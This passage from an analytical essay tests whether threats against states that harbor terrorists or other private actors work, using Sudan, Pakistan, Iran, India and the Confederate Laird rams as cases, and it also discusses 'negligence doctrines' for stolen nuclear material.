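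Several governments then demanded that Sudan stop sheltering such groups. The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1993. Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Libya also made this demand, because some of the groups in Sudan were trying to attack them. In June 1995, militants whom Sudan had sheltered tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in April 1996.

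By February 1996, Sudanese officials were asking the United States and other governments what they could do to ease the pressure. They offered to expel bin Laden to Saudi Arabia, which wanted him out of Sudan but would not take him. On 19 May he left for Afghanistan. Sudan put some of his companies up for sale and, according to a senior al-Qaeda prisoner, seized everything he owned in the country. The 9/11 Commission says the move significantly weakened him.

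This was probably successful coercion, but it worked through sanctions, isolation and the demands of neighboring states. Sudan could also comply more easily than the Taliban. Its president, Omar al-Bashir, had never been fully under Turabi's control, and his supporters were displacing Turabi's as the pressure grew. The government had also given up a guest before. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Turabi helped France capture Carlos the Jackal, an internationally wanted terrorist, in 1994. Bin Laden may have had his own reasons to go, since he had survived at least one assassination attempt in Sudan.

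Sudan did what American diplomats asked, but the diplomats asked for less than the United States later wanted. The ambassador, Timothy Carney, had instructions only to push Sudan to expel bin Laden, because no American court had yet indicted him. Sudan's defense minister, Fatih Erwa, later claimed that his government had offered to hand bin Laden to the Americans, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence that it had.

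After Sudan expelled him, bin Laden moved to Afghanistan, a more permissive host. American intelligence agencies estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps he supported there between 1996 and September 2001. So a host can comply with a demand and still leave the state that made it in more danger, if the group only moves elsewhere.

The missile strike on Sudan in August 1998 destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, more than two years after bin Laden had left the country. The CIA had reported that a soil sample from near the plant contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, and that bin Laden had financed the work. A National Security Council staff member warned before the strike that the link to bin Laden was uncertain, and the Commission found that no independent evidence had since supported the CIA's assessment. The strike used brute force to deny bin Laden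 a weapon. The United States then tried to coerce Sudan with a formal warning. Some of bin Laden's network had evidently stayed in Sudan, because in December 1998 American generals prepared options for a raid to capture one of his senior operatives in Khartoum.

In mid-2000 Sudan began talks with the United States about terrorism. On the night of 11 September 2001, Rumsfeld named Sudan among the countries that might have harbored the attackers, and two days later the State Department was planning, among other steps, to approach the Sudanese government directly. Sudan then gave American agencies more intelligence about al-Qaeda. On 28 September the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Sudan. The United States could have vetoed the decision but abstained.

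The doctrine may well have made Sudan cooperate faster, since Sudan had reason to fear another attack. But it had been looking for a way out of its isolation since 1996, and its talks with the United States had begun more than a year before 9/11. Sudan also received a reward within weeks, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from the effect of the promised reward. At most, the timing supports the claim that the threat accelerated a change already under way.

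A year after the attacks, Sudan was still cooperating but remained on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States removed it only in December 2020. By then the army had overthrown Bashir, and a new government had agreed to pay $335 million to victims of terrorism, including those of the 1998 embassy bombings. Twenty years after the attacks, Sudan was no longer a haven for al-Qaeda's leaders, mostly because of pressure and bargaining outside the doctrine.

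### Pakistan

Pakistan's main offense in 2001 was supporting the Taliban, which sheltered al-Qaeda. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2007) show that Pakistan had directly funded, armed and advised the Taliban. Its officers wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan for security against India, and Pakistani intelligence used Afghan camps to train militants for Kashmir. The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that bin Laden could have returned to Afghanistan in 1996 if Pakistan had disapproved.

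The Clinton administration tried to use Pakistan's influence, with little success. The United States could not offer rewards because it had already imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, feared that imposing the remaining sanctions would bankrupt the country and bring chaos to a nuclear-armed state with many Islamic radicals. The United States was therefore afraid to use the leverage that Pakistan's dependence gave it.

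After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in 1999, an American envoy asked him to do whatever he thought necessary to resolve the bin Laden problem as soon as possible, according to the 9/11 Commission. But Pakistani military aid continued to reach the Taliban after the UN embargo of December 2000.

After the attacks, the United States pressed much harder. Mahmud, the ISI chief, happened to be in Washington. On 12 September the new deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, told him that Pakistan must stand either with the United States or against it. The next day Armitage asked Pakistan to do seven things:

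1. Stop al-Qaeda's members at the border and end all logistical support for bin Laden.
2. Allow American aircraft to fly over the country and land there.
3. Give American and allied personnel access to its territory, including ports and air bases.
4. Provide intelligence.
5. Continue to condemn the attacks publicly.
6. Cut off fuel, recruits and military supplies to the Taliban.
7. Break relations with the Taliban and end support for them if the evidence implicated bin Laden and they continued to harbor him.

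Bush's senior advisers agreed the same day that Pakistan would itself be at risk if it refused. Powell, the secretary of state, announced that afternoon that Musharraf had agreed, and the American embassy confirmed on 14 September that he had accepted all seven points without conditions. He asked only for clarifications. Newsline (2003), a Pakistani magazine, reports that Musharraf consulted his military commanders but no political leaders, and told his cabinet almost three days after Mahmud gave Pakistan's consent.

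Musharraf said in 2006 that Mahmud had reported a warning from Armitage that the United States would bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age". Armitage denied using those words. The National Security Archive's account of the declassified cable describes a "stark choice" with no room for maneuver but mentions no threat of bombing, although the government has withheld parts of the text. Whatever Armitage said, Chamberlin told Musharraf that Bush's warning to harborers referred to the Taliban, so Musharraf could see the danger in continuing to back them.

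Musharraf also had reasons to accept other than the threat of an American attack. In a televised speech on 19 September, he told Pakistanis that India had offered the United States its bases and wanted Pakistan declared a terrorist state. Allen and colleagues treat Pakistan's rivalry with India as a reason for it to give way. Pakistan was also deep in debt and under American sanctions. The embassy reported that Musharraf expected political damage at home and needed to show that Pakistan was benefiting. Within weeks the United States waived many of the sanctions, and that December Pakistan's foreign creditors agreed to reschedule its debts.

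The threat therefore came with a large reward and a warning about a rival. Nobody can say how Musharraf would have responded to the threat alone. Pakistan already had the same rival and needed money in the late 1990s, and Musharraf was in charge from October 1999, but Pakistan's policy did not change until the United States was ready both to use force and to pay.

In the first year Pakistan did much of what it had promised. It opened its territory to the American campaign and dropped its open support for the Taliban. In November 2001, Powell credited Musharraf with freezing terrorist assets and controlling anti-Western protests, at considerable political risk. Over the next two years Pakistan helped capture Abu Zubaydah, an important figure in the training camps, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, puts the total number of arrests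 at more than 500, while The Globalist's *Why Pakistan Matters* (2004) puts it at more than 300, though both draw on the same passage of the Commission's report.

Pakistan did much less against the Afghan Taliban. Its army briefly entered the tribal areas on the border while American firepower still intimidated the tribes. These districts soon became "no-go areas" again, and the Taliban regrouped there, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. had "Absolutely No Inclination" to Negotiate with Taliban September 2001* (2010). In August 2007 Musharraf acknowledged that Afghan militants had support from Pakistani soil. Lack of control explains some of this, but Arsenault and Bacon judge that the army also chose to keep the Afghan Taliban.

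The invasion may have strengthened that choice. When Musharraf accepted the seven points, he said that Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul. In an early November 2001 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, Powell told Bush that Musharraf was worried that the Northern Alliance, which was hostile to Pakistan, would occupy the city. The Alliance took Kabul days later with American help. Having lost a friendly regime next door, Pakistan's army had more reason to protect what remained of it. By removing one host's regime, the United States probably gave the other host more to lose by complying.

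Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda also had limits. On 2 May 2011, American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, a garrison town where he had lived for years close to Pakistan's military academy. The raid was brute force against a person inside a nuclear-armed state. The United States no longer trusted Pakistan to act and did not warn it beforehand. No public evidence has established that Pakistan's leaders knew bin Laden was there.

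By 2021, twenty years after Musharraf accepted the demands, most of al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan were dead or in prison, partly because of Pakistani arrests and American drone strikes. The Taliban had survived in their Pakistani havens and ruled Afghanistan again. Armitage had told Mahmud that Pakistan's choice was black and white, "with no grey", but the Archive observed in 2011 that Pakistan had spent a decade both helping the American war effort and sheltering the insurgents.

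### Weakness and compliance compared

The three hosts were weak in different ways. The table gives a rough judgment of each as of September 2001, except that Sudan's compliance includes the 1996 expulsion.

| Host | Could it retaliate against the United States? | Did it depend on outsiders? | Could it control the group? | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Hardly | Yes, mainly on Pakistan, but Omar ignored sanctions | Probably | No |
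| Sudan | Hardly | Partly, and it wanted sanctions lifted | Largely | Mostly, but it began before the doctrine |
| Pakistan | To some extent, with nuclear weapons that could not reach American soil | Heavily, for money and for protection against India | In the cities, but poorly in the tribal areas | On access and often on al-Qaeda, but not on the Afghan Taliban |

Afghanistan and Pakistan count against the idea that a host gives in because it cannot retaliate. Afghanistan could do the United States very little harm with its own forces, yet it refused every demand, whereas Pakistan had nuclear weapons and made the largest change of policy after 11 September. This does not refute premise 3, because Pakistan could not reach American territory and was never a great power in the sense used here.

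Dependence fits the three cases better, provided that the rulers wanted what the coercer could withhold. Sudan's government wanted an end to its isolation, and Musharraf wanted money and protection against India. Afghanistan was extremely poor, and Bush pointed out in his speech of 20 September that the United States was its largest source of humanitarian aid, but this aid gave Washington no visible influence over Omar. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and Pakistan's dependence did not make it give up the Afghan Taliban.

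Premise 1 is true of all three countries only if "worked" means that the United States eventually got something it wanted by some means. On that reading, the invasion of Afghanistan counts as a success for the threat, even though the Taliban had refused to comply, and the doctrine gets credit for an expulsion from Sudan that happened five years before it. If "worked" means that the threat caused the host to act, it failed in Afghanistan and at most hastened cooperation in Sudan. Pakistan is the only remaining case, and there the threat, together with money and the fear of India, helped to produce real but partial compliance. The doctrine may also have deterred other governments from taking in al-Qaeda, but these three cases could not show that, because all three governments had dealings with the group before Bush announced the doctrine.

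## Why no great power was threatened as a harborer

The United States threatened three states, none of them a great power. This is weak evidence that a host's power mattered, because there are so few great powers. Suppose Washington had chosen its three targets at random from the roughly sixty countries with reported al-Qaeda members that Sadat mentions, and that Russia and China were both on the list. The chance of choosing neither would have been (58 × 57 × 56) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 90%. If Britain and France also count as great powers, the chance of missing all four is still about 81%. Governments don't choose targets at random, but the calculation shows that the record could easily look the same even if a host's power made no difference.

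Better evidence has to come from cases where fear of retaliation and its rivals lead to different expectations.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Premise 3 relies on Washington's fear of retaliation. If that fear explains the record, Washington wanted to threaten some powerful host but held back. It should also have been more willing to threaten hosts that could not hurt it, and gentler with hosts that could do more harm.

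Another possibility is that armed groups seldom base themselves in great powers, so the occasion never arose. Borowski and Fuchs (2012), in *Weak States and Terrorist Organizations*, cite a comparison of 162 countries from 1970 to 1997 which found terrorism strongly concentrated in failed or weak states. They argue that a government without control of its territory leaves a vacuum where groups can train, store weapons and plan attacks. But the comparison used attacks and deaths, which can occur outside the country where a group is based. Russia's ransomware gangs also show that some harmful private groups do well inside a great power.

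A strong state may also police such groups itself, because it has the means and the groups often threaten it too. A foreign government then needs only to share what it knows. This explanation assumes that a capable state is also willing, but for years France was unwilling to police Basque separatists.

Finally, alliances and law may offer easier remedies, such as extradition, shared intelligence and joint investigations, which would protect friendly hosts from the threat whether they were strong or weak. The law also helps great powers whether or not they are friendly. As Borowski and Fuchs note, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any resolution against their interests, so the council could never impose on Russia or China the sanctions it imposed on Sudan and the Taliban.

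The explanations disagree about three kinds of host:

| Explanation | Friendly host that cannot retaliate (Germany, Saudi Arabia) | Hostile host that can do limited harm (Iran) | Nuclear-armed host that supports a group (Pakistan, facing India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Nothing prevents a threat | A threat is possible but risky | No threat |
| Groups seldom settle in great powers | Threat, if a group is there | Threat, if a group is there | Threat, because a group is there |
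| Strong states police groups | No threat if the host acts | Threat if the host does not act | Threat if the host does not act |
| Alliance and law are cheaper | No threat | Threat | Threat, because there is no trusted legal channel |

### Germany, Saudi Arabia and Iran

Three of the four hijacker pilots on 11 September had belonged to a circle of Islamist students in Hamburg. Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on the United States for its defense, so Washington had no retaliation to fear, but it still made no threat against Germany. German police began searching for the group's remaining members within days, and Germany later sent troops to Afghanistan.

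The German prosecutions were slow. A Hamburg court convicted Mounir el-Motassadeq, a friend of the pilots, in 2003, but a higher court overturned the verdict the next year, partly because the United States would not let German judges question a key witness in its custody. After a second trial and further appeals, he was sentenced to 15 years. Another member of the circle, Abdelghani Mzoudi, went free. These results must have frustrated American officials, but German police were already trying to provide anything the United States could have gained by threatening its ally.

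Germany is an imperfect test, because the 2002 strategy covered only states that "knowingly" harbored terrorists, and no evidence has emerged that German officials knew of the 9/11 plot. The case still shows that a terrorist cell can form in a strong state, and that the United States may refrain from threatening such a state for reasons other than fear.

Saudi Arabia is a harder case. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi citizens, and although citizenship is not harboring, the kingdom was also an important source of al-Qaeda's money. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or its senior officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda, but it thought it likely that charities with significant government sponsorship had diverted money to the group. Because the doctrine covered aid as well as shelter, a strict reading could have led to at least a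 public warning, but Bush treated the kingdom as a partner.

The Saudi armed forces could not have threatened the United States, and the kingdom depended on American protection. It could have retaliated by cutting oil production, so fear might explain some of Washington's restraint, though a war in the Gulf would have disrupted the oil supply even without Saudi retaliation. The more obvious explanation is that Washington expected to gain more from the Saudis as partners than as enemies. For a time it may have expected too much, because the Saudi authorities began their full campaign against al-Qaeda at home only after the group threatened them directly by bombing housing compounds in Riyadh in May 2003.

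Neither friendship nor law protected Iran. The United States already listed it as a state sponsor of terrorism, and in January 2002 Bush named it as part of an "axis of evil". The 9/11 Commission found that Iran had let al-Qaeda members, including some of the future hijackers, pass through its territory before the attacks, though it found no evidence that Iran knew of the plot. After the Taliban fell, several senior al-Qaeda figures and some of bin Laden's relatives fled to Iran. Iran deported some and detained others, among them Saif al-Adel, a leading commander. In May 2003 American officials linked al-Qaeda members in Iran to the Riyadh bombings and broke off quiet talks with Tehran, but the United States did not attack.

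Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason the United States did not apply the doctrine to Iran. Iran had missiles and allied armed groups in Lebanon and Iraq, and American troops in Iraq were within easy reach. But Washington was also fighting two wars, and it could not be sure whether Iran was sheltering the al-Qaeda men or holding them as prisoners and bargaining chips. If Iran was keeping al-Qaeda commanders locked up, it was doing part of what the doctrine demanded.

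Iran is a problem for the argument whether or not fear of retaliation was the decisive reason the United States held back. Iran was not a great power, and it could hurt the United States far less than Russia could. If fear was decisive, then a host needs much less than a great power's strength to escape the threat, and the claim that the doctrine can reach smaller hosts looks doubtful. If the United States held back for other reasons, those reasons could have protected great powers as well.

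### India and Pakistan

Pakistan offers the closest test of whether a government will threaten a host that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, though it is not a great power in the sense used here, since China is its main strategic backer. It has supported groups that attack India, and it can destroy Indian cities. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) cites an estimate that Pakistan had 100 to 120 warheads in 2015.

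He also reports that Pakistan's General Khalid Kidwai said in 2002 that the country's nuclear weapons were aimed solely at India and that it would use them only if its existence were at stake. Kidwai gave three examples of what might threaten it, none of which a short raid on a militant camp would amount to. India could destroy most of Pakistan's conventional forces, strangle its economy or stir up large-scale subversion.

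India has confronted Pakistan in four main crises of this kind since 2001 in which it moved its armed forces:

| Crisis | What India did | What Pakistan did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02, after an attack on India's parliament | Massed its army on the border for about ten months without invading | Massed its own army | American diplomats obtained promises from Pakistan, and India withdrew in October 2002 |
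| September 2016, after an attack on an army base at Uri | Sent soldiers on brief raids across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir | Denied that the raids had taken place | Neither side went further |
| February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir | Bombed a site at Balakot, well inside Pakistan | Sent aircraft into action the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot | Pakistan returned the pilot within days, while the United States and others urged restraint |
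| May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir | Struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, then Pakistani air bases | Shot down Indian aircraft, then used drones and missiles against Indian bases | A ceasefire on the fourth day, for which President Donald Trump claimed credit and which India attributed to direct talks between the two armies |

On 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire with Pakistan, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in a televised address that India would no longer distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and the governments that sponsored them. This is close to Bush's wording of September 2001, although Bush spoke of harboring terrorists, not sponsoring them. Modi also said that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail. His speech shows that a government can announce a version of the harboring doctrine against a nuclear-armed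 host just after using force against it.

Pakistan's arsenal seems to have limited what India attempted. In 2001–02 India had its army in place but did not attack, though American diplomacy and the slow mobilization may have contributed. In 2016 it sent only small groups of soldiers a short way across the Line of Control. On the first night of its 2025 strikes, India said it had chosen terrorist sites and avoided military ones, and it attacked air bases only as the fighting grew. Litwak writes that Kidwai defended Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons by claiming that they had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations". They may have blocked a large invasion, but they did not prevent air and missile strikes, which India has used more extensively each time.

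The strikes have had less effect on Pakistan's conduct. In January 2002 Musharraf banned Lashkar-e-Tayyiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, the groups India blamed for the attack on its parliament, and that summer he promised to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. Both groups survived. According to South Asian Voices, Pearlman and Atzili count India's pressure in 2001 and 2008 as failures, and attribute the failures to a weak regime whose intelligence agencies kept helping militants the state had banned. The 2016 raids brought no visible change, and less than three years later Jaish-e-Mohammed carried out the bombing that led to the Balakot strike.

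After the 2019 bombing of Balakot, Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, of financing terrorism. But the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against terrorist financing, had put Pakistan on its watch list in 2018, which threatened the country's access to foreign money. That pressure probably contributed to the convictions at least as much as the bombing did. In 2025 Pakistan denied any part in the Pahalgam attack, and the ceasefire included no public promise to dismantle the militant groups.

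India had more success with covert attacks in the 1980s, when Pakistan's ISI was supporting Sikh separatists in India's Punjab state. South Asian Voices recounts that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had India's foreign intelligence agency form two teams for covert attacks inside Pakistan, one against general targets and one against the separatists. The heads of the two agencies eventually agreed to stop covert attacks on each other's soil. Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, had firm control of the army and the state, so he could keep such a bargain. Litwak cites an estimate that Pakistan had also reached the threshold of a nuclear weapon by about 1985–86. Each country could hurt the other with covert attacks, so each had something to offer in a deal.

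The United States also used force inside Pakistan when it killed bin Laden in 2011. Pakistan's prime minister, Yusuf Raza Gilani, then told parliament that any attack on the country's "strategic assets", meaning its nuclear arsenal, would meet "a matching response". His threat was about future attacks on the arsenal, and Pakistan did not respond to the raid itself with force. *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* (2011), Litwak's paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, adds that Gilani reaffirmed the relationship with the United States in the same speech. A nuclear-armed host's threat to retaliate is most believable when it protects what the host most needs to keep, which is seldom a foreign terrorist.

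### Punishing states for stolen nuclear material

Very high stakes can make even a threat to a nuclear-armed host believable, and American writers considered such a harm in the decade after 2001. In October 2001 a CIA source reported that al-Qaeda had smuggled a 10-kiloton bomb from the former Soviet arsenal into New York. The White House reportedly sent teams with radiation detectors to search the city. The report was false, but by a later estimate, a bomb of that size at Grand Central Station on a working day would have killed more than half a million people.

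Russia was one of the most likely sources of such a bomb or the material for one. Litwak thought guards and electronic locks made it unlikely that terrorists could steal and use a finished warhead. He worried more about the material. Russia held an estimated 679 tons of highly enriched uranium and 128 tons of plutonium at many sites, and one bomb needs only 15 to 30 kilograms of the uranium or 5 to 10 kilograms of the plutonium. Chechen militants had probed Russian nuclear facilities, and between 2009 and 2012 the state nuclear company dismissed 276 managers over corruption charges.

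The boldest proposal was to retaliate against the state whose nuclear material terrorists had used, if the United States could identify it. Anders Corr called this a "negligence doctrine" in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, published in March 2005 by the Nonproliferation Review. He borrowed from the law of negligence, under which someone who hands a gun to a child can be liable for the injuries that follow. Corr argued that terrorists are the immediate cause of an attack but are hard to deter, so the United States should threaten the state that failed to guard its stocks. This extends the reasoning behind the harboring doctrine to governments that never wanted the terrorists to succeed.

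Corr's abstract makes no exception for Russia, and many of his notes concern lax security there. He also cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the "end of mutual assured destruction". A threat to Russia would be easier to believe if the United States could destroy Russia's arsenal in a first strike, but few governments would risk their cities on that assumption. Corr notes that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, supported a similar idea called "expanded deterrence". As Corr describes it, this also applied to negligent states in general, with no exception for powerful ones.

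In the same issue of the journal, Caitlin Talmadge examined how the United States and Russia had worked together to secure Russian material. She found that this cooperation grew quickly in the 1990s and then stalled. She argued that it stalled because officials in both countries had taken too much control away from the scientists, who had built up trust with one another, and she proposed restoring the balance between officials and scientists. She treated Russia as a partner whose guards and accountants needed help.

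In *Nuclear Accountability* (Technology Review, 2005), Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, distinguished between a state that sells a bomb and a state that loses one. If North Korea sold al-Qaeda a bomb that destroyed an American city, he expected the United States to retaliate overwhelmingly. If the bomb had been stolen from a Russian or Pakistani arsenal, he expected a demand that all countries immediately secure their weapons and materials. He pointed out that the stolen material could also have come from American stockpiles, in which case a doctrine of retaliating for negligence would have applied to the United States itself.

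Michael Levi came closest to testing fear of retaliation against the alternatives, because he discussed Russia and Pakistan together. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Report Calls for New Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, he thought it unwise to threaten either country over lax security. He gave three reasons:

- Threats would undercut joint work to improve security.
- They would discourage a government from admitting that it had lost a weapon, when other countries might still help to recover it.
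- They would make that government harder to work with after an attack, when there might be more bombs to find.

These reasons apply whether or not the host can retaliate, so they cover Pakistan, whose missiles could not reach the United States, as well as Russia. They do depend on the host being careless but not hostile. Levi made an exception for North Korea because he thought its leaders might deliberately sell nuclear material if they expected no punishment.

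Litwak did appeal to fear of retaliation, writing in his 2016 book that the United States "would not plausibly retaliate in kind against Russia" over a stolen weapon because Russia could deliver a devastating strike in return. He thought a deliberate transfer by North Korea, by contrast, would justify ending the regime. But he also considered threats to Russia counterproductive, since keeping nuclear material safe required Russian help. Both are reasons not to threaten Russia, so we cannot tell from this case which matters more.

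Pakistan can help distinguish between these explanations. If fear of retaliation were the main obstacle, one would expect American officials to threaten Pakistan over its nuclear security more freely than they threatened Russia. Instead, they mostly paid Pakistan, spending about $100 million after 2001 to help secure the arsenal. Pakistan accepted the money but never let American experts visit the sites. American intelligence officials privately considered how little they knew about the security of those weapons one of their most serious intelligence gaps, and a threat would have made Pakistan even more secretive.

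Some writers did want to threaten Pakistan. A 2008 essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, argued that the United States should punish anyone whose "complicity, or gross negligence" made a catastrophic attack possible. Its main example was al-Qaeda's refuge in northwestern Pakistan, and it proposed holding local supporters and members of Pakistan's intelligence service responsible. The punishment could range from detention or confiscation to military force. The essay did not discuss what to do if the negligent state were Russia. That omission is consistent with the argument that such doctrines are meant for weaker states, but the essay may have focused on Pakistan simply because al-Qaeda's leaders were there.

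Official policy never settled the matter. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, Bush said that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, threatened to retaliate against states, organizations or individuals that might "enable or facilitate" terrorists' efforts to get such weapons. An article in the Australian magazine Eureka Street asked whether this amounted to a negligence doctrine. In 2010 the Obama administration again used the phrase "fully accountable", this time for any state that supported or enabled such efforts.

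Litwak thought this vagueness useful and suggested that the United States say only that it would take the country of origin "into account" in deciding its response. Such a statement covers Russia without committing the United States to attack it. It might also persuade a careless government to spend more on guards, since even a small chance of American retaliation would be frightening. But a threat this vague is easy to ignore, and the United States did not enforce even its explicit threat to North Korea. In 2007 it emerged that North Korea had supplied Syria with a prototype reactor. The Bush administration cited doubts about the intelligence and took no military action, and Israel bombed the reactor.

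These proposals are evidence of what American strategists thought, but no government has had to act on them. A president facing half a million deaths might reason less calmly than Levi. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, also warns that other nuclear powers could misread each other's moves after such an attack and escalate. That risk would make threatening a nuclear-armed host more dangerous than its arsenal alone implies.

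### Is the exemption true by definition?

A critic could object that this testing was unnecessary, because premise 3 follows from defining a great power as a state that can inflict unacceptable harm in retaliation.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "unacceptable" means. If it means harm so great that no government would risk it for any benefit, then a government that threatened a host would show that the harm was acceptable, and the host would no longer count as a great power. No case could then contradict the premise, and it would explain nothing.

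The definition works better if it refers to something one can check before a crisis, such as whether a state could destroy several of the coercer's largest cities even after an attack on its own forces. A state with that capability can still face threats, as the Soviet Union did over its missiles in Cuba. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, the United States also threatened to hold communist leaders accountable for the actions of their allies and agents, but not for the actions of private groups living on Soviet soil.

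Deciding who counts as a great power only after seeing who was threatened carries a similar danger. Pakistan falls outside the definition because it relies on a stronger state, China. But fear of retaliation depends on what a host can do in reply, and China's support does not reduce the damage Pakistan's missiles would do to Delhi. The case is therefore evidence about how fear of retaliation affects a coercer, even though it is not a case of one great power threatening another.

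India's record counts against the strong form of premise 3, which holds that the doctrine needs a host that cannot hit back. India has announced a version of the doctrine and used force against Pakistan, which hit back in 2019 and 2025. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the more harm a host can do, the smaller the punishment a coercer will risk, unless the stakes are extreme. Under that claim, a great power could expect to escape an invasion like the one that removed the Taliban, but not necessarily sanctions, covert action or a limited strike.

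## Cases in which great powers answered for private actors

Private actors other than armed groups can also harm other countries from inside a host state. Shipbuilders in Britain, criminal hackers in Russia and chemical companies in China have all done so, and each time the United States demanded that the host government stop them. All three hosts were great powers. If any of these demands came with a threat to punish the host, premise 2 is false, at least for punishments milder than invasion.

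### British shipyards and the Confederate navy

When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy, the Southern states that had broken away, had no navy and no means of building one. It sent an agent, James Bulloch, to buy warships in Britain, which had the world's strongest navy and had declared itself neutral.

The Foreign Enlistment Act forbade British subjects to equip or arm ships for a foreign war. But the government thought it needed proof of a violation before it could seize a ship, and by then the ship had usually gone. Historion's *Chapter XIII. The Laird Rams*, a reprinted chapter of diplomatic history, describes how Bulloch used this gap. His lawyers advised that a private yard could build him a warship if he hid its owner and destination, left off the guns and hired no crew in British waters.

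In the summer of 1862 the Laird shipyard, across the river from Liverpool, was finishing a ship for the Confederate agent James Bulloch under the number 290. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, protested repeatedly and sent evidence. Earl Russell, the foreign secretary, replied each time that he had passed the matter to the proper departments. On 31 July the government telegraphed orders to stop the ship, but it had left Liverpool three days earlier. It took on guns from a second British ship in the Azores and became the *Alabama*. According to DIPublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*, the ship reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. Many American shipowners moved their ships to foreign flags to escape it.

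The Lairds were also building Bulloch two ironclad rams, 230 feet long with armor four and a half inches thick. Each had an underwater spike about seven feet long on its bow that could sink the wooden warships blockading Southern ports. The *Alabama* could raise the cost of the war for the North, but the rams might break the blockade.

The United States began pressing Britain months before the rams were ready. In March 1863 Congress passed a bill that let the president license privateers, private ships with permission to capture others. Officially they would hunt ships like the *Alabama*, but William Seward, the secretary of state, hinted that the trade of friendly neutrals might be "incidentally and indirectly affected". Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, understood that he meant British trade. With President Abraham Lincoln's approval, Seward also asked Lyons to tell Russell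 privately that the departure of more such ships was "to be deprecated above all things". One historian credits Seward with alarming Britain without openly threatening war, which would have hurt British pride and might have led to the war the Confederacy wanted.

Adams protested about the rams three times in July and again in August. Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, supplied him with evidence. American Heritage's *Man Who Stopped Rams* describes how Dudley hired detectives and questioned seamen and dock workers. But on paper the rams belonged to a French merchant named Bravay, and on 1 September Russell told Adams that the government had no legal grounds to interfere.

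On 5 September Adams wrote that he hardly needed to point out that "this is war" if a ram sailed against the United States. Two days later, in *Charles Francis Adams to John M. Forbes*, he told a friend in Massachusetts that one of the rams might soon steam up to Boston. On 8 September Russell informed Adams that the government had ordered both ships to be kept in port.

### What stopped the rams

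Russell had decided to detain the rams before he read the threat, although the order of events makes it look as if the threat worked within three days. He told the House of Lords in February 1864 that he had made the decision on 3 September. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he quoted his private letter of that day to the prime minister, in which he called the conduct of the men who had ordered the ships "so very suspicious" that he had directed officials to hold them. The Earl of Derby, who led the opposition, asked why Russell had then told Adams on 4 September that the matter was still under consideration. Russell answered that he had been in Scotland and that the Treasury had not yet replied.

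Another peer argued in April that the government had decided only on 5 September, but conceded that Adams's last note had probably made no difference. According to Hansard, he read out a letter in which Austen Layard, Russell's deputy, said that the orders had scarcely gone out when the note arrived. He also asked what "flood of information" could have reached the government in the two days after it told Adams it had no evidence. A magazine article from the period, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, gives a partial answer, reporting that new evidence arrived between 1 and 4 September and that Egypt's government denied claims that it was the buyer.

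Adams did not expect the note to work either. He wrote in *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1863* that he intended it "Only to gain time", and he thought a break between the two countries more than probable. He also admitted holding back the part of his instructions that described what Washington would do if the rams sailed, because he feared that disclosing it would end any chance of a way out. When he heard on 8 September that Britain would hold the ships, he wrote that he doubted he had ever felt greater relief.

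The longer campaign of pressure is harder to dismiss. Gideon Welles, the American navy secretary, wrote in his diary that his own ironclads and Britain's fear of privateers were "the best law, and our best safeguards" (reprinted by Civil War Notebook, 2017). Welles had an interest in crediting the navy, but the British government knew by then that a second *Alabama* could endanger British merchant ships. Russell also had reason to deny that he had given way. He told Adams on 25 September that no hint of hostilities would make Britain go beyond its law. Adams replied that he had made no such hint and had only pointed out that an injured country must defend itself.

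This exchange let both men deny that a threat had changed British policy. Sechser argues that states resist stronger challengers partly because giving in invites more threats. A host that gives in loses less of its reputation if the coercer is willing to disown the threat, and a great power probably has more reputation to lose than most states.

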